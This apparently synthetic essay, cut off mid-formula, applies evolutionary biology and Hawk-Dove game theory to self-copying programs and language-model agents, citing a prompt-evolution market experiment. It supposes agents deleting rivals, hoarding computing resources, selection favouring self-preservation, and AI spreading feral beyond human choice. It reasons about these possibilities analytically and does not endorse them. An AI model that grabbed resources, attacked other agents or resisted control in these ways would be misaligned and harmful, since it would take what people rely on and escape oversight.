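# Evolution, scarce resources and conflict among artificial agents

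## When programs can evolve

Evolution by natural selection can happen to anything that is copied, if the copies vary, resemble their originals and multiply at different rates. Computer programs can meet these conditions. They also need resources to run (processor time, memory, energy, or the money to buy these), and the supply is limited, so programs that multiply will eventually compete for them.

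Two self-copying programs, A and B, might arrive over a network at a machine with memory for only one more program. Each searches for free memory and writes a copy of itself there. A has the shorter code, so it finishes first, and B finds no room and halts. If B also had a routine that erased whatever occupied the memory it needed, A would still finish first, but B would then delete it. In both cases only one of the two programs remains because the machine has no room for both, but only B wins by destroying its competitor.

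Evolution requires a population in which some variants can become more common, and one race on one machine involves no such population. There would be one if the race ran on thousands of machines and the winners sent out copies, some of them slightly altered. Thomas Ray's Tierra, a system of self-copying machine code from the early 1990s, held a population of this kind inside a single computer.

### Lewontin's conditions

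The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the standard list of what evolution needs in *The Units of Selection* (1970), which reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals in a population differ, different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates, and fitness is heritable, meaning that parents who contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring who do so too. The principles don't depend on a particular mechanism of inheritance. Genes and culture satisfy them, and in principle a file on a disk does too. Such things are called replicators, a term for anything that leaves copies and passes its features on to them.

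Lewontin's wording has needed some correction. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) pointed out that fitness itself need not be heritable. If tall parents have more children and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height brings no advantage from then on. Godfrey-Smith summarizes evolution by natural selection as change in a population due to inherited variation among its members that causes them to reproduce at different rates.

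The words "causes" and "rates" in that summary both matter for programs. "Causes" excludes differences due to luck, and "rates" accounts for time, which a plain count of offspring misses. Suppose programs of one type split into two copies every day, and programs of another type do so every other day. Each program leaves the same number of offspring, but if each type starts with one program, after ten days there are 1,024 of the first type and 32 of the second.

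Heredity can also be loose. Offspring only have to resemble their parents more than they resemble a random member of the population.

### Four cases

A language model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training has set and that determine what the model writes. Anyone who holds the weight file can copy it, and a language-model agent (a model running in a loop with tools, so that it can act as well as answer) could copy its own. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) classes this as replication without evolution, because the copies are exact and there are no differences for selection to act on. That is right for one model and its descendants, but selection can occur when several different models are in circulation. The models differ, each file passes on its features perfectly, and the model that people or agents copy most will take a growing share. This selection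 produces no new models and stops once one model has displaced the others.

The second case is a system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer places before the user's input. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran populations of twenty agents that used the same model and differed only in their system prompts. The agents answered arithmetic questions for pay. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the experiment removed it, picked one of the five most profitable survivors, and had the model rewrite that survivor's prompt for the replacement. All three conditions held, because rewriting supplied variation, the parent's text supplied heredity, and which agents left descendants depended on money. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent over 25 rounds. In a market that charged for output length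 but not for errors, it fell from 37 to 10 percent.

It is harder to say whether a model evolves when its developer retrains it. The new version starts from the old weights, so heredity is strong. The variation is not random, because the developer changes what seems to need changing. The new version also keeps what the old one learned in training. Biologists call this inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, and it is rare in nature. The case could still count as evolution, because Godfrey-Smith's summary allows directed variation and does not distinguish between natural and artificial selection. But it may lack a difference in reproduction. If each model has a single successor, no variant leaves more copies than another. If the developer trains ten candidates and builds the next version on the best one, the candidates do differ in reproduction.

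Even then, selection may explain little of the result. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) showed mathematically that a purely Darwinian population can take arbitrarily long to adapt to a changed environment if the individuals with the best behaviour are rare at the start. Inherited learning removes that dependence, because every lineage can improve directly instead of waiting for those individuals to spread. Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, add that engineers make large leaps and borrow ideas across lineages, which blurs the lines of descent. They regard evolution as less Darwinian the more foresight steers it. It seems better to treat the retrained model this way, as a matter of degree, than to classify it as Darwinian or not.

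The last case is a computer worm, a program that spreads copies of itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. Some worms spread far more widely than others. Boudry and Friederich count most computer viruses as marginal cases of Darwinian evolution, since they reproduce at different rates but have no source of mutation, and the same applies to a worm that sends out identical copies. Such a worm can fill a network without ever adapting to the defences it meets there. If its author alters it and releases a new version, it resembles the retrained model. The worm therefore fails the test even though it copies itself more vigorously than any of the other programs. A program doesn't need to copy itself to pass, since the prompts in the simulated market passed without that ability.

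### What copies inherit and what they express

In the market experiment, an agent's money depended on its behaviour, but a new agent inherited only the text of a prompt. The prompt corresponds to an organism's genotype, and the agent's accuracy and token use when it ran correspond to the phenotype, the traits an organism expresses. Tokens are the word fragments in which language models write, and providers charge by the token.

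A program can inherit a change that has no effect on what it does. Hintze built a very small replicator, a program that trains a small language model to write out the program's own text. To one version Hintze added 1,027 bytes of comments, lines that the machine copies but never executes. In one descendant, a copying error turned "ever" into "evs." inside a comment. All 20 of its offspring carried the error, and it made no difference to anything they did. A program can also do something well without its descendants inheriting the ability. An agent in the simulated market might by chance reason well about one sum, but it had no memory, so it could pass on that success only through its prompt.

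The line between what an agent learns and what it inherits depends on what gets copied, which varies from system to system. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list prompts, memories, adapters (small sets of extra weights), tools, code and policies as things that can persist and be passed on in an agent system. When new agents start with their predecessors' memories, what one agent learned becomes part of what the next inherits.

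Selection acts on the inherited part only through the expressed part, and it can change other traits along with the one selected. The market that charged for output put no price on accuracy, but accuracy still collapsed because prompts that suppress long output also suppress the written working that gets sums right.

### Fitness, selection and drift

The fitness of a replicator is the expected number of viable copies it leaves, where a viable copy is one that can itself leave copies. When Hintze took 20 offspring from the first replicator in a lineage, 14 were exact copies and the other six carried fatal errors, so only those 14 count. Fitness is an expected number because the actual number also depends on luck. *Fitness as a Function* (1986) discusses the standard example of identical twins who grow up in the same environment and have the same fitness, even though one has many children and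 the other has none. When types copy at different speeds, the copies of each type must be counted over the same length of time.

Suppose a machine has ten slots, five holding program A and five holding program B. Each day every A writes four copies, two of which are broken, and every B writes three that all work. A has a fitness of 2 and B a fitness of 3, although A does more copying. At the end of the day the machine clears its slots and refills them by drawing at random from the working copies, 10 As and 15 Bs. On average B gets six of the ten slots. With a very large number of slots, B's share would rise from 50 percent to 60, then 69, then 77 over three days. This is selection, in which a population changes because some heritable variants leave more copies than others.

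Because a blind draw fills the ten slots, B will finish the first day with fewer than the five it began with about one time in ten, despite its advantage. If A is mended so that both programs leave three working copies, neither has an advantage, but the draw still gives an even split only 30 percent of the time. Otherwise one program gains slots and starts the next day with more. Eventually one program will hold all ten, by chance and not because of any advantage in its code. This kind of change is called drift. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* compares it to a blindfolded person taking coloured balls from an urn, where a large handful will roughly match the mix in the urn but a small one may look quite different. Drift therefore matters most in small populations. It can also carry along features that selection does not affect, such as the misspelt comment.

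When one family of programs takes over a population, that is weak evidence of selection until someone has measured how often it happens through drift alone. Pilgrim and colleagues ran a third set of populations with no market, removing two agents at random each round and copying others at random. After 25 rounds, an average of 6.7 of the 20 founding lineages survived, so chance alone had wiped out about two thirds. In the market that charged for output, the average was 1.3.

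A replicator's fitness also depends on its environment. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues with two kinds of self-copying RNA molecule, an original and a mutant. Both doubled in number every minute in the ordinary mixture, but with an inhibitor added, the original took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0.

### Competition and conflict

Agents compete when they use the same limited resource, so that one agent's gain leaves less for the others. An agent engages in conflict when it gains or keeps a resource by harming another agent, for instance by theft, sabotage or deletion. The first version of the race for the machine's memory involved only competition, and the second added conflict.

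Selection requires neither scarcity nor harm. Lewontin's example is two strains of bacteria in more nutrient broth than they can use. If one divides faster, it becomes more common, though it takes nothing from the other. Scarcity limits the total population, so every place one type fills is unavailable to the other. But scarcity alone does not make them harm each other. The agents in the simulated market never traded, communicated or met. They competed only in the sense that the population had twenty places, and the descendants of profitable prompts filled those that bankrupt agents had vacated.

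Writers on AI sometimes confuse outcompeting a rival with destroying it. Hintze mentions both the ecological principle that two species cannot stably share one niche and the "dark forest" idea from science fiction, in which species that meet must compete and may eliminate each other. The ecological principle does not require violence, since a species can disappear because its rival breeds faster on the same food. Violent elimination requires a rival that can destroy the other species and leaves more descendants by doing so.

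Competition for resources could also kill people, even if no system ever attacked them. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* warns that an efficient self-replicating AI would sooner or later divert resources vital to human survival.

Whether conflict evolves depends on the benefit of attacking and the resources it uses. Program B's erasing routine takes up memory, and copying it takes time. While most machines have spare space, the routine doesn't help B, and a version without it spreads faster. When every machine is full, erasing the occupant may be the only way to get in. Scarcity therefore increases the benefit of attacking, but that benefit may still not outweigh the extra memory and copying time.

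### Selection without intention

Programs don't need to want anything for this to happen. Pilgrim and colleagues never told their agents the payment rule, or that they could go bankrupt, and gave them no feedback. The model that rewrote the prompts was not given the rule either. Yet in the market that charged for output, prompts came to include lines such as "Silence is mandatory". This happened without any agent working out that brevity saved money. Agents that wrote long answers ran down their balances, and when one went bankrupt, its replacement got a rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the most profitable survivors, which were the agents that had written least.

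This makes the evolutionary argument about AI different from a better-known one, instrumental convergence, the idea that a sufficiently intelligent system will seek to preserve itself because almost any goal is easier to reach if the system keeps running. As the philosopher Maarten Boudry notes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), that argument depends on contested assumptions about how intelligence relates to motivation. Selection can favour self-preserving behaviour in things with no goals, as it has in viruses.

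Whoever decides what to copy may still act with intention. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) describes a breeder scenario, in which humans decide which AI systems get copied, and an ecosystem scenario, in which AI systems spread by their own success, without human choice. Boudry and Friederich call nearly the same two things domestication and going feral. How close AI is to the ecosystem scenario is still disputed, as in *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026).

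### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical theory can establish exactly when attack, restraint or decay follows from given assumptions, but not whether any actual software satisfies them. Experiments with self-copying machine code show evolution over many generations, and researchers can inspect every copy. The programs are tiny, though, and live in worlds that researchers designed. Language models and agents are much closer to the systems people use, but experiments with them tend to be short, and often the experimenter's rules do the copying and removing, as in the simulated market. Software in the world faces real shortages and rivals, but people wrote most of its code, which makes it hard to separate the effects of selection from those of planning. Arguments about future AI extrapolate furthest and have the least evidence to test them, so they depend on the other kinds of work for support.

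## Game theory of contests over a scarce resource

A program benefits from a routine that erases a machine's occupant as long as the occupants can't do the same to it. If they can, the program risks being erased every time it attacks. So whether attacking benefits a program depends on how many others attack. Game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies situations like this, where each party's outcome depends on what the others do.

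Biologists took up game theory in the 1970s to explain why animals hold back in fights. Males of many snake species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks won't strike an opponent that has turned its side to them. The accepted explanation at the time was that all-out fighting would endanger the species. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, thought this insufficient, because selection for the good of a group works only in rather special circumstances. They asked instead whether holding back could benefit the individual animal.

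### Hawks and Doves

The simplest form of their model has two strategies. A Hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt. A Dove makes a show of competing but retreats if the other attacks. Winning is worth V and an injury costs C, both measured in expected offspring, or for programs in expected viable copies. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, set out the payoffs, which go to the strategy named at the left of each row:

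| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 |

Two Hawks are evenly matched, so each has an even chance of gaining V or losing C. Each of two Doves also has an even chance of gaining V, but neither gets hurt.

Let p be the share of Hawks in a large population whose members meet at random. A Hawk earns p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V on average, and a Dove earns (1 − p)V/2. Subtracting one from the other gives the Hawk's advantage, (V − pC)/2. The replicator equation turns this advantage into a rate of change, on the assumption that each type multiplies at a rate set by its payoff:

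dp/dt = p(1 − p)(V − pC)/2

The factor p(1 − p) is zero when only one type exists, because selection has no variation to act on. When both types exist, Hawks become more common while p is below V/C and less common while it is above. The population therefore settles at p = V/C if V is less than C, and Hawks take over completely if V is greater than C.

Suppose C is 10 and V is 4. When a tenth of the population are Hawks, a Hawk averages 3.3 and a Dove 1.8, so Hawks spread. When nine tenths are Hawks, a Hawk averages −2.3 and a Dove 0.2, so Hawks decline. The two types do equally well at 40 percent Hawks. A fight takes two Hawks, so 16 percent of meetings are fights. Doubling the prize changes the picture as follows:

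| | V = 4 | V = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Hawks | 40% | 80% |
| Meetings that are fights | 16% | 64% |
| Mean payoff | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Mean payoff if all were Doves | 2 | 4 |

The prize has doubled, but everyone is worse off because they lose more from the extra fighting than they gain from the larger prize. In general the mean payoff is V(1 − V/C)/2, which rises with V until V is half of C, then falls to zero when V equals C. A population of Doves would avoid the loss, but it couldn't last, because a single Hawk among them would win every contest and its descendants would spread.

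### What makes a strategy stable

Maynard Smith and Price called a strategy evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative does better once most of the population has adopted it. If E(I, J) is the payoff to strategy I against strategy J, then I is evolutionarily stable when, for every alternative J, either E(I, I) > E(J, I), or E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J). The second condition is needed because a mutant that does as well as the residents can become more common by drift until mutants often meet one another. The residents must then do better against mutants than mutants do against each other.

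At V = 4 and C = 10, attacking with probability 0.4 is evolutionarily stable, while pure Hawk and pure Dove are not. Every alternative earns the same payoff against this strategy as the strategy earns against itself. But against an alternative that attacks with some other probability P, the resident strategy earns more than the alternative earns against itself, by C(0.4 − P)²/2. When meetings are random, the population can reach the same balance either with 40 percent of its members always attacking or with every member attacking 40 percent of the time.

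"The Logic of Animal Conflict" (1973) tested five strategies by simulating 2,000 contests between each pair. A win added 60 points, a serious injury subtracted 100, and each dangerous move had a 10 percent chance of causing such an injury. Restraint benefited the individual as long as it was ready to retaliate. A strategy called Retaliator, which fought harmlessly unless attacked and then fought back, averaged 29.0 against itself. Hawks averaged −19.5 against each other and −18.1 against Retaliators.

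Retaliator narrowly fails Maynard Smith and Price's strict definition of stability, although they called it stable. A strategy named Mouse, which always fled from danger, did exactly as well among Retaliators as they did, so it could become more common by drift. Once Mice exceeded 7 percent of the population, an occasional attack became advantageous because the opponent might be a Mouse.

The result also depends on how dangerous an attack is. "The Logic of Animal Conflict" notes that if a single dangerous move caused serious injury 90 percent of the time, whoever struck first would have the advantage, and Hawk would become stable. It adds that such species are probably rare. These conditions may describe software better, since a deleted program can't retaliate.

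### Scarcity, backups and the value of fighting

Scarcity sometimes raises V, the difference between the winner's expected payoff and the loser's. Suppose a place on a machine lets a program leave ten viable copies, and a program that retreats has a 60 percent chance of finding another place as good. The retreating program leaves six copies on average, so winning adds only four. If places become scarce and the chance drops to 20 percent, winning adds eight. These are the two cases in the table, and with C still at 10, the share of Hawks doubles.

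But C need not stay at 10. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, pointed out that the cost of losing a fight is the difference between fighting and losing and retreating instead. An animal with poor prospects if it retreats has little to lose, even if the fight kills it. The same applies to the program, if defeat means deletion and it has no other copies at stake. When places are plentiful, a defeated program loses the six copies it could have expected after retreating, so C is 6. V is 4, which gives two thirds Hawks. When places are scarce, it loses only two copies, so C is 2. V is then 8, and everyone fights. On these assumptions, Hawks take over completely once the chance of finding another place falls below one half.

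Scarcity can also lower V. If there are as many machines as before but each has less memory, each win yields fewer copies. Galanthay, Křivan and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of Aggression in Consumer-Resource Models*, showed that the predicted effect of scarcity depends heavily on such modelling choices. In their first two models, V was proportional to the amount of food available, so richer environments tended to produce more aggression, a result that earlier researchers had found counterintuitive. Their third model let animals feed alone and let Hawks steal food that others were handling. When deaths from causes other than fighting were rare, the average share of Hawks rose as the environment became poorer. When such deaths were more common, the share rose and fell without a simple trend.

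A shortage of computing resources favours attack when it leaves the loser with few alternatives, but may discourage attack when it only makes each prize smaller. Whether scarcity leads to conflict therefore depends partly on which resource is scarce and what a losing program can do next.

Cheap backups would lower C, the damage from losing a fight. This is an inference from the formula, since the biologists did not consider organisms that can be restored from a file. Suppose V is still 4 and backups halve C from 10 to 5. The share of Hawks rises from 40 to 80 percent, and the share of meetings that end in fights rises from 16 to 64 percent. Each fight does half the damage, but there are four times as many, so the average damage per meeting doubles from 1.6 to 3.2. Average damage is greatest when C equals V. Below that point everyone already fights, so better backups can only reduce the damage.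 Backups that work fairly well could therefore be worse for the population than either no backups or perfect ones.

A backup, however, is useful only if it has somewhere to run, which it may not have in a full network. And if restored programs immediately retake their places, the winner gains less, which lowers V as well.

Fights also take time, and a Hawk gains nothing while it is fighting. In the third model of Galanthay and colleagues, Doves therefore died out when fights were brief but survived when fights were longer. Deleting a file takes very little time, which is another reason to expect software to be nearer the aggressive end if it could attack at all.

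### Overuse without fighting

Programs can ruin a shared resource without attacking anyone. Suppose two programs share a machine, and each can start an extra process. The process earns its owner 3 units but slows the machine down, at a cost of 4 units that the two programs share equally. The payoffs to the program in each row are:

| | Other holds back | Other starts a process |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −2 |
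| Start a process | 1 | −1 |

Each program does better by one unit if it starts the process, whatever the other does. But if both start one, each ends up with −1 instead of the 0 it would have had if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The Hawk-Dove game is also a prisoner's dilemma when V exceeds C. At V = 12 and C = 10, two Hawks earn 1 each and two Doves earn 6 each, yet Hawk is always the better choice.

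The incentive to start an extra process grows with the number of users. If ten programs share the machine and split the same total loss, each loses only 0.4 units from its own extra process and has a net gain of 2.6. If all ten start one, each is again at −1. *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) describes the same structure in a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps the proceeds, while the damage from overgrazing falls on every herdsman, so each keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin's herdsmen calculate, but selection can favour programs that start extra processes without calculating anything.

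In Hardin's story, tribal wars, poaching and disease delay the tragedy for centuries by keeping down the numbers of people and cattle. The tragedy begins when life becomes stable. The herdsmen compete but aren't in conflict, since the harm they do to each other is only a side effect. Peace among programs likewise wouldn't guarantee that a shared machine keeps working.

Competitors can also use up a resource in the effort to obtain it. In *Evolution of Behavior in Family Games*, Bergstrom (2000) describes a litter competing for a fixed supply of milk, where each animal's share depends on its effort relative to the others'. If shares are proportional to effort and the competitors are unrelated, two of them will together spend half the value of the supply on competing, and ten will spend 90 percent. Maynard Smith and Price analysed a similar contest between two opponents who can't injure each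 other, won by whichever persists longer. The stable strategy is to give up at a random time, with the effort each is prepared to spend equal, on average, to the value of the prize. The contest ends as soon as one gives up, so each spends half that value on average, and together they spend all of it. Two programs that keep retrying for access to the same locked file could waste processor time in the same way.

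### Competitive exclusion

The ecological principle that two species can't stably share one niche should also hold for two kinds of program that need exactly the same resource. Hardin (1960) summarized the principle in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* as "Complete competitors cannot coexist." It applies when both populations do the same thing in the same place and one multiplies at least slightly faster.

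Hardin's illustration is a bank with two depositors, one earning 2 percent interest a year and the other 2.01 percent. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes one million, in proportion to what each holds. The second depositor's share keeps growing until he has nearly all the money. Starting from equal deposits, his account needs about 47,000 years to reach 99 percent of the total. If the bank paid these rates every hour instead of every year, it would take a little over five years, and programs can copy themselves much faster than once an hour.

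The favoured competitor doesn't always win in practice. Hardin describes more than a decade of experiments in which Thomas Park kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. One species always died out, but under some conditions which one died out varied. Drift is one possible reason.

Competitors can coexist by using different resources. If one program runs short of memory first and another runs short of processor time, each limits its own growth more than the other's, and both can persist. Hardin admits that this makes the competitive exclusion principle awkward to test, because when two species coexist, ecologists can always keep looking for a difference they had missed. The principle is safer as a reason to look for a difference than as a forecast that one competitor will vanish.

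A single resource can support two types if they compete for it in different ways. In the models of Galanthay and colleagues, Hawks and Doves eat the same food but can coexist because Hawks lose time and lives in fights with other Hawks, while Doves mainly lose food to theft. Fighting limits Hawks most when they are common, which allows Doves to persist.

### Relatives and Hamilton's rule

So far, a program has gained nothing from sparing its rival except avoiding a fight. That changes if the rival carries copies of the same heritable instructions. The biologist William Hamilton showed in the 1960s that selection can favour helping another at a cost to oneself if r × benefit > cost, where r is the relatedness of the two. Bergstrom defines r as the chance that two relatives share a gene through a common ancestor, which is one half for full siblings and one eighth for cousins. For exact copies,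 r is 1. This is ordinary natural selection. The belief that it is a special kind for families is the first of twelve common misunderstandings listed in Dawkins (1979).

In the shared machine example, a program that holds back loses one unit and spares its neighbour a loss of two. By Hamilton's rule, selection then favours holding back if r is more than one half. Siblings would be exactly at this threshold, and copies, with an r of one, would be well above it.

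The rule works here because the game is additive: what an individual loses by holding back and what its neighbour gains are the same whatever the neighbour does. Hawk-Dove isn't additive, because an attacker loses nothing against a Dove but a lot against a Hawk. Bergstrom recounts how Alan Grafen used this game to show that weighting a relative's payoff by r can give the wrong answer when individuals have fixed strategies. A better method is to work out whom each type meets.

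### Assortment

*Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict* (Baker, Dall and Rankin, 2012) uses r to measure assortment, the tendency to meet one's own type more often than chance would produce. With probability r, a player is matched with its own type; otherwise it meets a random member of the population. If p is the proportion of Hawks, a Hawk meets another Hawk with probability r + (1 − r)p, and a Dove meets another Dove with probability r + (1 − r)(1 − p).

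Putting these chances into the payoff table gives:

- Hawk: [r + (1 − r)p](V − C)/2 + (1 − r)(1 − p)V
- Dove: [r + (1 − r)(1 − p)]V/2

The difference between the two simplifies to (1 − r)(V − pC)/2 − rC/2. The first term is the old advantage of being a Hawk, which now applies only to random meetings. The second is the price Hawks pay for meeting each other more often. Setting the difference to zero gives the stable share of Hawks:

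p = V/C − r/(1 − r)

At V = 8 and C = 10, random meetings gave 80 percent Hawks. With assortment r at 0.25, the share of Hawks falls to about 47 percent, fights drop from 64 to 28 percent of meetings, and the mean payoff rises from 0.8 to 2.6. A modest amount of assortment can also eliminate Hawks, which the threat of injury alone could not do. They vanish when r reaches V/(V + C), which is about 0.44 here and would be about 0.29 at V = 4.

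This threshold applies to programs that are always Hawks or always Doves. If each program instead attacks with some probability, and its copies inherit that probability, the stable probability is V(1 − r)/[C(1 + r)], which reaches zero only when r is 1. At an r of 0.44, these programs would still attack in about 31 percent of their encounters. Language-model agents may be closer to programs that attack with some probability, because the same agent can respond differently to the same situation.

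Assortment often arises because offspring stay close to where they started, as copies on the same machine or network might. Baker and colleagues caution that relatives who live together may also compete for places, which can cancel the benefit of sparing them. If a machine has room for ten programs and copies of one program fill nine places, a program that spares a neighbour mostly keeps another of its own relatives out of that place. Restraint is an advantage only if programs meet near home but compete for places over a wider area.

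### Do copies of one model count as kin?

Relatedness, r, compares the chance of meeting one's own type with the chance of meeting it at random, where type is defined by the heritable feature behind the behaviour in question. Copies of a language model can therefore have identical weights without being close kin. In the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues, every agent ran the same model and only the prompts differed, so sharing weights made no two agents more closely related than any other two. If the agents had been able to delete each other, selection could have favoured a prompt that told its agent to do so.

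It would be different if several models were competing for use and the weights of each were copied as it spread. A tendency in the weights to spare agents built on the same model could then become more common, since the spared agents would carry it too. These agents might still have opposing goals, for example if one were instructed to get computing time for a company and another to get the same time for a competitor. Whether the tendency in the weights or the instructions would then determine their behavior is an empirical question that can't be answered from relatedness.

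Differences in budget change the costs and benefits in Hamilton's rule, but not relatedness. An agent about to run out of money gains more from an hour of processor time than a rich one loses by giving it up. If both carry the same heritable tendency to help, selection can favour the rich one giving way. If copies inherit budgets, though, lineages with more money will leave more copies for that reason alone, which makes it harder to tell what selection is favouring.

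Relatedness also does not by itself produce restraint without a history of selection. A developer who starts a thousand copies of a model today gets whatever behaviour training produced, however closely related the copies are. Copies might still hold back without that history, because identical programs in identical situations tend to do the same thing. Bergstrom offers a related maxim: act as you would if your relative had probability r of doing whatever you do. A program that could count on its copy to mirror its choice would expect to be attacked if it attacked. Different goals and budgets weaken this reason for restraint too, because they put the copies in different situations.

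It seems best to treat copies of one model as kin only for features that vary in the population, pass to copies, and still govern behaviour when the agents' instructions conflict. Two agents with the same weights and prompt may well qualify as kin, but for agents that share only their weights, kinship has to be shown case by case.

### Repeated meetings

Unrelated programs can restrain each other if they are likely to meet again. Suppose the two programs on the shared machine have a probability w of playing another round after each one. A reciprocator holds back in the first round and then copies the other program's previous move. Two reciprocators earn 0 in every round. Against a reciprocator, a program that always starts the extra process earns 1 in the first round and −1 in each later round. Its expected later losses exceed its first-round gain when w is more than one half, which means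 the two programs play more than two rounds on average.

A population that never holds back is also stable, because a lone reciprocator loses out in its first round with everyone it meets. But a little assortment can get reciprocity started. If partnerships last ten rounds on average, reciprocators can spread from very small numbers once r exceeds one eleventh, whereas restraint in single meetings needed an r of more than one half.

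Reciprocity requires more of programs than relatedness does. A reciprocator has to remember its partner's last move and recognise the partner when they meet again, which is hard if programs can change their names. It must also survive the first betrayal to retaliate, so retaliation can deter a neighbour from taking too much processor time but not from deleting the reciprocator in its first move.

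### Ownership

A convention can settle a contest even between strangers. Maynard Smith and Parker considered a strategy of fighting when one already holds the resource and retreating when one doesn't. Two players who follow it never fight, and if each is the owner half the time, each earns V/2 on average. With V = 8 and C = 10, that is 4, five times what the mixture of Hawks and Doves earns. A Hawk in such a population averages 3.5, because it keeps the resource without a fight when it is the owner but must fight for it when it isn't. A Dove averages 2. The strategy is therefore stable against both Hawks and Doves, as it is whenever V is less than C.

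The convention that the owner keeps the resource can work even if owners are no stronger than newcomers and value the resource no more. The opposite convention, in which the owner always yields to the newcomer, is just as stable in the basic model. Any difference between the two sides can settle who yields, if both can see it and agree on what it means. For programs, the difference could be time of arrival or a signed record of who reserved the machine.

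The convention is weakest when the resource is scarcest. Grafen argued that if owners keep their territories for a long time, only owners reproduce, and vacant territories are rare, then an animal that respects ownership will probably leave no offspring. It loses almost nothing by fighting, so C approaches zero and V is no longer less than C. Grafen called this the desperado effect. It doesn't affect the speckled wood butterfly, whose territories are patches of sunlight on the forest floor. The patches soon disappear and new ones form, so a butterfly that retreats can expect to find another.

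Grafen amended the theory by distinguishing conventions that create permanent losers from those that don't. Deferring to age can be stable because the young will be old one day. If all reproduction goes to winners, though, deferring to adult size can't be stable, because the smallest adult will stay the smallest and never reproduce. By the same reasoning, programs would have more reason to respect a queue, or a lease that expires, than a rule that lets the first arrival keep a machine permanently. An operating system that stops programs from writing to each other's memory doesn't rely on restraint, because it makes attack impossible.

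### Programs that read each other's code

Unlike animals, which have to guess what an opponent will do, programs can sometimes find out by reading the opponent's code. *Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) mentions work on "program equilibria", in which agents inspect one another's logic before they act. The simplest such program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects.

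In the game of the shared machine, the code reader gets 0 against a copy of itself and −1 against a defector, a program that always starts the extra process. Two defectors also get −1 each when they meet. The code reader therefore never does worse than the defectors around it, and does better as soon as it meets a copy of itself. Once code readers are common, a new defector gets only −1 while everyone else gets 0. The code reader doesn't need memory or repeated meetings, because reading its partner's code lets it cooperate only with copies of itself, even when partners meet at random.

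Comparing the text of programs is also very brittle. In Hintze's experiment, a copying error changed one word in a comment and had no effect on what the program did, but it would make two code readers treat each other as different programs. A more tolerant program could check what the other's code does instead of how it is written. This is much harder, and two programs that each simulate the other before deciding may never finish. Inspecting code also doesn't protect against a program that displays one piece of code and runs another, and many real systems don't let outsiders see their code at all.

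### What the models assume

The calculations above take the list of strategies as given. Maynard Smith and Parker stated that a strategy can be stable only against a specified set of alternatives. They reported that other researchers had already found a second stable outcome among the five strategies of 1973, a mixture of Hawks and Bullies, where a Bully attacks but retreats if the opponent fights back. A language-model agent can devise a move that isn't on the list or change its approach halfway through a contest, and a proof that a strategy is stable against Hawks and Doves doesn't cover either case.

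The replicator equation is also only one description of how strategies spread. *Introduction to Evolutionary Game Theory* (Sigmund, 2011) calls it the simplest and applies it to both inheritance and social learning. Agents that work out their best reply to the current population, instead of copying whoever is doing well, follow different equations, which *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) surveys alongside the replicator equation. All the equations used here also assume a very large population. On a machine with room for only ten agents, random drift could eliminate the Doves or the Hawks even where the theory predicts a stable mixture.

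The basic model ignores the resources used in copying. A small fixed reduction in payoff is easy to add. If the code for attacking takes up memory and copying time that lower its carrier's payoff by k, the stable share of Hawks drops from V/C to (V − 2k)/C. With V = 4, C = 10 and k = 1, the share halves from 40 to 20 percent. Effects on copying that depend on the outcome of the contest are much harder to include. A program that has just stolen energy has more to use for copying, and its victim has less. Jha and colleagues point out that evolutionary game theory normally treats payoffs and copying as separate operations supplied by the modeller, whereas in their own machine-code experiment with energy theft, both draw on the same energy supply.

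Galanthay and colleagues note that V and C are hard to measure even in animals, so they rebuilt the game from quantities such as feeding rates and the length of fights. Direct tests are also uncommon. According to *Lethal combat over limited resources*, an experimental study of parasitoid wasps, few species allow researchers to vary the value of the resource, the density of competitors and their relatedness. Software should be easier to experiment on, because a researcher can set all three and count every copy. Without such measurements, researchers can use the theory to predict which way a change in V, C or r would shift the share of attackers, but not whether a particular population of programs is above or below the point at which attacking brings a net benefit.

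## How copied code deteriorates

The game theory of contests assumes that strategies are copied reliably, so a Hawk's offspring are Hawks. Real copying can introduce errors, which biologists call mutations, and most mutations that have any effect are harmful.

A line of copies can lose working functions in three ways. Copying errors can build up faster than selection removes them. A function can decay because programs without it leave just as many copies. Or a rival program can damage the code, for example by overwriting part of it.

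Copying errors, the decay of unused functions and damage by rivals need different remedies. More accurate copying stops errors from building up. A function that no longer affects survival will last only if something makes survival depend on it again, such as a test that every new version must pass. Barriers between programs protect against damage by rivals, but the other two problems would occur even if no program ever attacked another.

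### The error threshold

In *Selforganization of Matter and the Evolution of Biological Macromolecules* (1971), the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurately a molecule must copy itself to survive competition. He treated the molecule as a string of symbols, so the argument applies equally to a program.

Suppose a program has L instructions, and each one independently has a probability u of going wrong when the program copies itself. The chance that a copy is intact is (1 − u)^L. Suppose also that the program leaves σ copies, intact or not, for every copy a competitor leaves. It persists only if

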